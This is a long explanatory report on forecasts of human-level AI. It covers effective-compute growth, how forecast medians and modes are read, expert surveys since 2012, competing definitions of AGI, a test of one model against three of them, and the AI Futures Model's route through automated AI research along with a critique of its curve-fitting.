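# When neural AI might reach human-level capability, and whether teams of agents would go far beyond it

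## What is being forecast

Forecasts of human-level AI are estimates of when machines will match people at most or nearly all cognitive work. As of late 2026, some forecasters expect this between 2027 and 2029, others in the 2030s, and others near 2050. Many of those who expect it soon also expect that large numbers of AI systems working together will become far more capable than any one of them. This is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

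### Neural AI, agents and teams

The forecasts are about neural AI, which is AI built from artificial neural networks. A neural network uses a long list of numbers, often hundreds of billions, to turn an input into an output. A computer sets these numbers through training. It feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A large language model is a neural network trained first to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing, and then to give useful answers and solve problems.

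A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and responding to the results. Usually, ordinary software passes the goal to a model, carries out whatever action the model's output specifies (such as searching the web, editing a file or testing code), returns the result to the model, and repeats until the job is finished or the budget runs out. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional scenario of the coming years, describes AI changing from tools that follow specific instructions to something closer to an employee, which takes a request over the office chat and makes substantial code changes on its own.

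An agent team is several agents working on one task. One agent may divide the job and assign the parts while others check the results. Alternatively, many agents may try the same problem separately, and a final step picks the best attempt. The agents can all be copies of a single model.

The best AI systems of December 2026 do some things extraordinarily well but are still unreliable at others. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*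 (2026). Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, list other feats from the year, including translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafting repairs. Models have done less well at office work. The research group Epoch AI gave models some of its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them as it would grade a person. The two leading models averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Newer models followed within weeks, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. The six included the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's index of AI capability,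 which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

### Effective compute

Most AI forecasts rely on one quantity that has grown steadily for a long time, such as computing power, which the field calls compute. Effective compute is compute multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms, so a method that needs half the calculation for the same result counts as a doubling of the hardware.

Genewein and colleagues build their estimate of its growth from three factors. Better chips give about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, a rate that has held for six decades. Spending on AI hardware has risen about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Together those two make 3.75, which fits the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the computing used for the largest training runs. The third factor is algorithms. To measure it, researchers fix a level of performance and track how much calculation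 it takes to get there. Their classic case is AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012: the calculation needed to match its score has fallen about threefold a year. The product is

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. Effective compute, then, grows about tenfold a year: a thousandfold in three years and, if the trend were to last a decade, ten billion times.

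The product is rounded down because each factor is uncertain and the errors multiply. One newer estimate puts the gain from algorithms at six times a year, which alone would raise the product to 22.5. The spending figure is the most likely to fall, because no industry can multiply its budget by 2.5 every year for long. Small differences in the rate compound over time. A decade of fivefold annual growth gives a factor of about ten million, compared with ten billion at the tenfold rate.

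Even if spending stopped growing, chips and algorithms would still improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed piece of AI work would fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold annual fall, a job that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If both trends held, today's most expensive AI work would become cheap even if no better model ever appeared.

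The effect of a tenfold increase in effective compute on capability is much less certain. If each equal step in capability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, exponential growth in compute produces only steady progress. Capability would instead grow exponentially if it rose in proportion to effective compute. Genewein and colleagues leave open both possibilities and everything between them. Forecasters who agree on every number above can therefore still disagree by decades about when AI will reach human level.

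### How to read a forecast

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years, and the single year that reaches the public is usually the median or the mode of that distribution. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened, and the mode is the single most likely year. For AI, the median tends to be later than the mode. The event cannot happen earlier than today but could happen very late or never, so the distribution peaks in the near future and has a long tail of later years.

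In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the first-named author of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had published a probability distribution for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and the middle 80% of his probability ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He put 28% on the current American presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that, and 24% on anything later. This forecast could fairly be reported as "2028", "2030" or "perhaps not for 25 years". Ord complains that people treat a named year as a deadline and may start to say the forecaster was wrong once it passes.

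That happened to *AI 2027* itself, a scenario published in April 2025 that tells the arrival of superhuman AI as a dated story, with the decisive events in 2027. The year in the title was the authors' mode, or most likely year, but many readers took it for their central estimate. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, gives Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI at the time of publication as 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's as 2031. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the drafting began, and moved shortly before the launch. The group kept the date because 2027 was still his most likely year and also, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says, "because it would be annoying to change".

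A story needs dates, and the mode is a defensible way to choose them. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that he and his co-authors wrote what they thought most likely on the main points, then added details they knew were individually improbable, such as the exact goals an AI would have.

In January 2026, newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project had pushed back the prediction in *AI 2027*. According to the group, the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* all compared the old mode, or most likely year, with newer figures of a different kind, either a median or the output of a model run on its middle settings. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of two to three years, but the delay looks like three or four years when measured from the date in the title. The group concedes that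 it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

Forecasts also come with conditions, which headlines tend to drop. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival by some date if nobody slows the research down, and a 25% chance of a slowdown that would push arrival past that date. The unconditional probability is 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%. Dropping the condition therefore makes arrival by that date slightly unlikely rather than likely, even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed. If governments or companies do slow the work, a missed date is weak evidence of whether the original forecast was sound.

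There is still a good reason to forecast this way. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a government cannot learn from a bare 20% chance of some event whether its own actions would change the odds. They recommend asking how the dates move under different levels of investment or different diplomatic choices.

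### The record since 2012

The best-known older survey is by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defining it as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and told respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the median date for a 50% chance was 2040 across all respondents, and between 2040 and 2050 in each group. The overall median for a 90% chance was 2075. The mean date for a 50% chance was much later than the median, at 2081, because a few people chose dates many centuries away and nobody could offset them by choosing a date in the past.

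Only 170 of the 549 people replied, and 72 of those had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for human-level AI across most cognitive work. That group gave 2040, while the highly cited AI researchers gave 2050, so the overall figure depends partly on who answered. The experts also disagreed widely about the method. Asked which approaches might contribute most, 39.6% chose artificial neural networks, fewer than chose cognitive science, and 13.6% chose swarm intelligence, the listed option closest to a team of agents.

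Forecasts from a few years earlier had even longer timelines. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of those polled thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% answered "never".

Forecast dates have moved closer quickly since about 2020. Ord notes that the average forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about five within a five-year window, so the expected date moved some 40 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that in large surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, to 2047. The median a decade before was 2040, but that question set a much lower bar, the typical human in most professions, so comparing the two dates cannot show that experts have grown more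 cautious. The AI Futures Project traces Kokotajlo's median from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022, and Lifland's from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Both men pushed their dates back during 2025, Lifland's to 2035, before the sharp turn of November 2026.

### Human-level AI and super-agents

All those dates are for a single system compared with people. The second forecast is about what happens when many systems work together. In this report, a super-agent is a team of agents that pursues common goals and is far more capable than any of its members.

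The two forecasts are linked because software can be copied perfectly, including its memory. Once one AI can do a person's job, ten thousand copies can do it too, if there is hardware to run them. Genewein and colleagues note that if effective compute keeps growing at its present rate for ten more years, there would be enough to run more instances than there are people on Earth for every AI instance running today. They add that copies can share what they have learned faster than any human organisation can.

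The gap between human-level AI and superintelligence is large. *From AGI to ASI* starts with a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks and ends with superintelligence, which must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes between the two, several of which could operate at once: larger versions of existing systems, new kinds of AI, AI that improves AI, and teams of agents. Someone can therefore expect superintelligence but doubt that teams of agents will produce it.

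Human-level AI could also arrive without any super-agent following. Ten thousand copies of one model may share the same blind spots and so agree on the same wrong answer. Some work has to be done in sequence, and adding workers does not speed it up. If these limits are severe, a world with human-level AI would have a great deal of cheap, competent labour but nothing that greatly outclasses a good research institute. Müller and Bostrom's survey respondents gave a median 10% chance that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence existing, and a 75% chance within thirty years. Among the highly cited researchers, the medians were 5% and 50%. The question was about machines in general and did not mention teams, so the results show only that experts did not expect greatly superhuman machines to follow immediately from human-level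 ones.

The reverse is also possible. Every agent might lack some ability that people have, such as learning a job by doing it for a year, so that no single agent ever matches an ordinary person across the board. A team of such agents might still far outdo any of its members, and any human group, on large problems that can be divided into parts and checked part by part. Engineers working together build airliners that none of them could build alone. Finding out whether agents combine as well as engineers do requires comparing a team with one of its own members on the same budget, because tests of single models can't settle the question.

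## What "human-level" must mean for a forecast to be testable

A forecast of human-level AI for 2028 can be proved wrong only if "human-level" is defined precisely enough to tell which systems qualify, and often it isn't. One forecaster may mean a system that matches a capable office worker, and another may mean one that matches the best living expert in every field, so they can agree about the technology and still give dates decades apart. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) says this imprecision makes forecasts hard to compare and calls for a testable definition.

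### What a forecast has to fix

The meaning of "human-level" depends on which people the AI has to match. Genewein and colleagues use the median person as their standard for AGI. That is a very low bar in any field that takes training, because a system can match the typical adult at tax law while knowing next to nothing about it. Todd objects in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers hire specialists, not people picked at random, so specialists are the useful comparison. He describes a 2023 scheme from Google DeepMind with separate levels for AI that beats half of skilled people, 90% of them, and all of them. No human could match the top performers in both chemistry and fiction, because the best chemist and the best novelist are different people, so a test that required both would be harder than any person could pass.

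People's abilities also depend on their tools. A mathematician with a computer algebra program can do far more than one with a pencil. Genewein and colleagues point out that the human standard rises as technology improves, and that in the extreme case people could equal any superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem. A forecast needs to specify a date for the human standard as well as one for the machine.

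The definition must also specify which tasks count and what share of them AI must be able to do. If AI does eighteen of a job's twenty tasks better than the person who holds it, it meets a 90% threshold, but the employer still needs someone for the other two. If AI must do every task, the date depends on the hardest paid task. If the definition includes physical work, the forecast also has to cover robotics.

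Cost and reliability can each change whether a system counts as human-level. A system that does a lawyer's work at three times the price has matched the lawyer's ability but will replace very few lawyers. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a ten-step job without a mistake only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), if errors are independent and none are corrected.

A hundred copies of a model that check one another's work may finish a job that a single copy can't, so the forecaster has to decide beforehand whether the whole team counts as one system. If it does, the cost limit should apply to the team's total cost. Somebody must also judge the outcome by a deadline, with enough evidence to decide. AI companies can use a model internally before they sell it, so the public may not learn that it reached the threshold until some time afterward.

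### The definitions in use

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts gave AI researchers two definitions. High-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour applies the same condition to every occupation rather than every task. Both definitions exclude aspects of work where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them.

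The most carefully drafted definition comes from a standing panel of experts and experienced forecasters, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. It must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour, and it is compared with human performance in 2025. The question is when more than half the panel will agree that such a system exists, so the panel itself is the judge. However, a footnote in the same article describes AGI as beating top human performance on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, a standard that a system could miss if it beat the 90th percentile but lost to the very best.

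OpenAI's charter defines AGI much more loosely, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Todd takes this to mean that an employer would prefer the AI for almost any job, but "most" could equally mean just over half of the work, measured by hours or by wages, with or without physical labour. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly also had a financial test, which was whether an AI can generate $100 billion in profit. An accountant could check that, but it would measure commercial success. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) notes that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

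The AI Futures Project uses a series of milestones for AI capability. The lowest is the Automated Coder, AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A higher milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), AI good enough that a company would rather have it work alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers work without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is higher still, and is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI.

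The two lower milestones compare AI working alone with people working without AI. A company could therefore reach either one even if people working with AI still did much better than AI alone.

Hendrycks and colleagues instead base their definition on the testing of human intelligence. They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they measure this using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. They score ten broad abilities, worth ten points each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. They divide each ability into smaller parts with their own pass marks. For example, two points for science require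 proficiency in two of physics, chemistry and biology, and top marks on two American school-leaving physics exams are enough for physics. Anyone can do the grading, so different graders may give the same system different scores.

OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 got the full 10 points each for reading and writing and for mathematics, 9 for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning, 6 for hearing, 4 each for working memory, retrieval and vision, 3 for speed, and 0 for storing new long-term memories. A score of 100 is a higher standard than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, since Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, rather than someone with a college degree.

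They also distinguish AGI from what they call Replacement AI, which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Much confusion about forecast dates comes from treating the two as the same.

| Definition | People to match | Tasks | Cost and speed | One system or many | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues) | Human workers | Every task | Cheaper than people | "Machines", number open | None named |
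| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | Human workers | Every occupation | Cheaper than people | "Machines", number open | None named |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | At most 5 times human cost | One commercial system | Majority of the panel, before 2100 |
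| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | Humans, unspecified | Most economically valuable work | Not stated | "Systems", number open | None named |
| Powerful AI (Anthropic) | Nobel Prize winners | Most relevant fields, and anything a person can do remotely | 10 to 100 times human speed | Millions of copies | None named |
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company's software engineers | Coding at that company | Not stated | Number open | The company's own preference |
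| SAR | A team of the world's best AI researchers | AI research | Not stated | Number open | The company's own preference |
| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Not stated | "An AI" | None named |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Well-educated adult | Ten mental abilities | Speed is one of the ten; cost not stated | One model | Anyone who runs the tests |

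The table has no column for reliability because only the last definition includes success rates, such as more than 85% on a set of questions about everyday physical common sense. Under the other definitions, a forecaster could count a system that usually succeeds or require one that nearly always does.

### How the wording moves the date

The researchers in the 2023 survey gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, and the same chance of being able to do every occupation by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were closer together, at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

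These answers are very hard to reconcile. The second date was 69 years after the first, but it seems it should have been no later. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or perhaps one large complicated task, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it seems they can do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in all three rounds of the survey, in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

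They don't know why, but they suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking through real jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some people may have pictured physical labour when they read "occupation" but not "task", or may have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions. If the last two explanations are right, respondents were filling in details that the question should have specified.

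The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents named the year by which they would give a 10%, 50% or 90% chance. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Under the same definition, which covered every task, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away (roughly 2040) and the second put it 34 years away (roughly 2057). The headline figure of 2047 combines the two groups with equal weight. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which form is more accurate.

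Limiting the question to mental work may bring the date closer, though the evidence for this is weaker. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters who had taken part in the previous year's exercise gave a median of 2030 for AI better than humans at "every cognitive task". They had volunteered to forecast AI progress, so the difference from 2047 could come from the people, the later survey date or the word "cognitive", and the data can't separate these explanations. A published date is close to useless without the wording of the question, and even with the wording, it may be off by decades because of how the question was phrased.

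### Turning Anthropic's prediction into one that can fail

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House recommendations for AI policy, and said in a blog post about them that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described such AI in an essay and summarized it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his description, it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use everything available to a person who works by computer, and can finish, on its own, tasks that take hours, days or weeks. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

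This is vivid, and hard to mark as right or wrong. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to fix that in late 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. The description left a good deal for him to settle. "Smarter" names a quality of mind, and he wanted something to observe, so he asked what such a system would be able to automate. He arrived at three tests:

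- It could do all or virtually all of AI research and development, with progress at least about as fast as human labour would achieve.
- In most relevant scientific fields, it could do virtually all the research work that people can do remotely, for any one company at a time.
- It could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though perhaps not all at once, since there might not be enough computing power.

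He would consider the prediction clearly false if AI obviously can't do any of the three at the start of July 2027. He first took "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year, then extended it to six to be charitable.

Many outcomes would still fall between clear failure and fulfillment of the prediction, such as AI that ran its own research but could not do an accountant's job. Greenblatt treats AI research as the least that Anthropic must have meant, and as the easiest part to judge, at least for people who work at an AI company. The other two could take longer to judge, because an AI needs time to learn what a particular job involves and because the strongest models might not be on sale.

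Greenblatt also had to guess the probability. "We expect" sounds like more than 50%, but Anthropic wrote in its submission only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". He settled on about 50% for Anthropic and gave 6% as his own figure. A miss would therefore have a probability of 50% on Anthropic's view and 94% on his, which favours his view by a factor of 0.94 / 0.50, or just under 2. A hit would favour Anthropic's view by 0.50 / 0.06, or more than 8. One missed date would be mild evidence against Anthropic's judgment, and Greenblatt warns against reading too much into it.

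To learn something sooner, he worked out what people should see before March 2027 if powerful AI were to finish training then. He shortened the timetable in *AI 2027* to 60% of its original length and read off the stages. Research engineers at AI companies would work 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and about 5 times by September. By December 2026, AI would do all or virtually all research engineering. He himself expected roughly the March 2026 speedup by December 2026. Anthropic never endorsed the timetable, so missing its stages counts against his reconstruction of the company's view and only indirectly against the company. The timetable was still better than waiting until July 2027, because people who disagreed about the end point could see by mid-2026 whose forecast was closer to what was happening.

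Some measurable signs are still poor tests. Amodei had also predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code. Anyone inside a company could check this by counting lines, but Greenblatt thought it a poor measure. At the time, AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed, but the staff estimated that it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

### A prediction with no definition

The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, closes with predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. The last of the nine predictions in its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reads, in full, "AGI 2027."

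The other eight predictions are very different. One is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable when an AI agent buys something, which anyone will be able to look up. Two concern parts of human-level ability. The first is that an autonomous AI team that chooses its own agenda will beat human-led model research given equal time and computing power, which comes close to the SAR milestone. The second is that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without a model upgrade. That would be good evidence of the long-term learning on which GPT-5 scored zero.

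The report's record shows why such details matter. It has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. One of the latest misses was a prediction that a major retailer would get more than 5% of its online sales from purchases by AI agents, while spending on advertising to those agents reached $5 billion. Agents did buy things in 2026, so without those numbers the report could have counted the prediction as at least a partial hit.

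Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), calls Benaich's AGI prediction impossible to grade, because at the end of 2027 some people will say that AGI is here, others will say that it is far off, and neither side will be able to prove the other wrong. Lee also offers two defences. The prediction may be more of a flourish for the report's tenth anniversary than a measurement. And where nobody agrees on what AGI is, choosing a definition more or less chooses the answer, so leaving it out could be the honest course. The second defence doesn't work, because if the definition decides the answer, a date without one has no content, and Benaich could have picked any row of the table above and said which.

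### One model under three definitions

We can test Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model in late 2026, against the panel's definition, the one in *A Definition of AGI*, and the Automated Coder.

Fable 5.2 does not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which requires a system to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Falling short in one occupation is enough to fail, and Fable 5.2 did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Epoch is one small organisation with its own way of grading, but a model that falls short of an acceptable colleague there has not beaten a 90th-percentile professional in the same occupation.

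*A Definition of AGI* scores models out of 100, but Fable 5.2 has no official score. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 57 and lost ten of the other 43 points for long-term memory storage. Fable 5.2 would therefore score between 57, if it has fixed none of GPT-5's weaknesses, and 90, if it has fixed all of them except long-term memory storage.

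The ten points for memory may be within reach, depending on what the examiner allows. An agent can write notes to a file and read them back the next day. Todd expects software of this kind to raise a model's score, especially for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of such devices, and use the term "capability contortion" for when a system relies on a huge working memory to make up for having no lasting one. Two careful examiners could therefore mark the same model ten points apart, depending on whether they allow such aids. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for settling claims about AGI, points out a related gap in the definition, which leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted.

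Only Anthropic can say whether its AI has reached the Automated Coder level, because the test is whether the company would rather lose its AI or all its engineers. One hint for outsiders is a figure Lee cites from Benaich, based on Anthropic's internal data: Claude led 26% of the company's work on model research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still led about three quarters of that work, which is strong evidence that AI had not reached the SAR level by then. It is much weaker evidence that AI had not reached the Automated Coder level, because a company could value AI above all its engineers while its researchers still decided what to build.

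The same model fails one test, falls somewhere short of the threshold on another, and may or may not have passed the third. Someone who wanted to call the model human-level could still find a criterion to support that. For example, Amodei's essay says powerful AI can "prove unsolved mathematical theorems", and Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified, fits that description.

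### Uneven ability and the case for several thresholds

These results raise the objection that there is no such thing as a human level. A model can be far better than every living mathematician at one task and worse than a new office assistant at another. Todd surveyed the field in early 2026 and found AI superhuman at reading and recall, but worse than almost all people at any project lasting more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Combining these abilities into one score requires weighting them, and no fact determines what those weights should be.

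Critics of *A Definition of AGI* make this point. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that can't retain anything between sessions should be called generally intelligent, yet with equal weights such a system loses only ten points out of 100. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets strengths hide the weaknesses that limit a system, and proposes a score based on coherence instead. Different formulas can correctly summarize the same results with very different scores. GPT-5's ten marks have an ordinary average of 5.7 out of 10, but their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is zero because one of the marks is zero.

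Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They write that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they advise people to publish the whole profile along with the total. If anyone suspects them of choosing convenient tests, they can reply that psychologists drew up the list of abilities before the argument about AI began. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that a system therefore can't pass by excelling at a favourable selection.

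A high cut-off also removes most of the problem with averages. Khoja, one of the co-authors, has forecast even odds that a company will release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028. Such a model would have lost fewer than five points in total, so it must have more than half marks in each of the ten abilities, and a high score in mathematics could not make up for having no memory.

The more thorough reply is to give up on a single threshold. Todd suggests that forecasters stop arguing over "AGI" and instead predict when several narrower events will happen, each of which matters for a different reason. AI that automates coding would bring in a great deal of money for further research. Automated AI research could speed up everything after it. AI that does most remote work for no more than a skilled person's pay would change the labour market, and AI with robots that could make its own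 chips and solar panels might set off an industrial boom. This approach works even if AI's abilities are uneven, because the events can be forecast separately and may happen in an unexpected order. Forecasting several events also gives critics more chances to catch an error, and the early forecasts can be checked while there is still time to act on the rest.

Narrow thresholds can be vague too. Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog have complained that nobody has said how many exceptions "virtually all cognitive tasks" allows, and that they can't tell what point the Automated Coder marks. One of them suggested watching for when a company's spending on AI approaches its spending on engineers' salaries. That would show up in the company's accounts, unlike a preference between two hypothetical losses, but cheap AI could do all the coding without ever costing as much as the staff it replaced.

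The most demanding thresholds may turn out to matter least. If AI stays uneven, it could transform scientific research years before it can do enough ordinary work to qualify as TED-AI or meet the panel's definition of AGI. Even an accurate forecast of when AI will reach those thresholds would then miss the transformation of research.

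## The case for human-level AI in 2027 to 2029

Most people who expect human-level AI before 2030 think AI companies will automate AI research first, and that the automated researchers will then improve AI at everything else far faster than people could. The AI Futures Project has turned this argument into a numerical model.

### The route through AI research

The first stage of the AI Futures Model covers coding and ends with the Automated Coder. The model combines the work of a company's human engineers and AI agents into total coding labour, with the agents contributing more as effective compute grows. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. The AI Futures Project sets the top of that curve above 100%, because a ceiling of exactly 100% would mean that people stayed better than AI at some important coding tasks forever.

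Someone still has to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, a skill that AI researchers call taste. Companies have more ideas than they have computing power to test, so a researcher who picks better experiments makes more progress with the same machines. The model places AI on the human range of taste and moves it up as capability grows. The project's forecasters think the best researcher's taste is roughly four times as valuable as the median researcher's, so AI would still have a lot to add after automating coding. The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR.

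From there, better AI finds more efficient algorithms, which raise effective compute, which produces better AI. Two things slow this loop. The first is that experiments need computing power, which extra researchers don't supply. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. On that assumption, doubling the rate of discovery without more computing power takes four times the labour. The second is that the easy discoveries go first, so each new one takes more work than the last. The speed-up fades unless AI improves fast enough to overcome both effects. If it does, progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware, which the field calls a software-only singularity.

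In August 2026 the project added another delay to the model. A company benefits from a better algorithm only after training a new AI with it, which takes time, so very fast takeoffs became less likely. The model leaves out AI that designs and manufactures better chips, so two of the forecasters, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, adjusted their own forecasts by hand, which shortened the final stage.

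AI that excels at AI research would not obviously become good at law or medicine as well. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked Daniel Kokotajlo about this part of the argument. Kokotajlo answered that many of today's weaknesses, such as how much data models need to learn something, would disappear fairly quickly once research sped up, and that the resulting AI could learn any job from experience. Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who took the other side, gave a software-only singularity a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil thought this was probably their biggest disagreement.

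### The first model and its critic

The model that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025 was simpler. It forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One of its two methods used time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. METR had found that time horizons were growing exponentially. The forecasters chose a time horizon to represent a superhuman coder, extended the trend to that point, and then moved the date earlier because they expected AI to speed up research in the meantime. The model gave December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030 because he added time for unknown errors in the model.

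That summer a computational physicist who blogs as titotal went through the code and published a very long critique. The main complaint was about the shape of the curve. The forecasters put about 40% on a plain exponential and another 40% on a "superexponential", in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling takes five months and every later one takes 10% less time than its predecessor. The doublings take 5 months, 4.5 months, 4.05 months and so on, and the whole infinite series adds up to

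5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in just over four years, wherever the forecaster sets the threshold. titotal plotted two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, that both fitted the measurements closely. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months of work. The measurements couldn't show which was right, so the forecast depended heavily on which curve the forecaster picked.

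titotal had smaller complaints too. Every simulation started from a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's chart showed wide error bars. One of the two main forecasters put the threshold at a month and a half and the other at ten years, a factor of 80 apart. titotal also found that the model had been tested little against data and that the write-up misdescribed the code in places.

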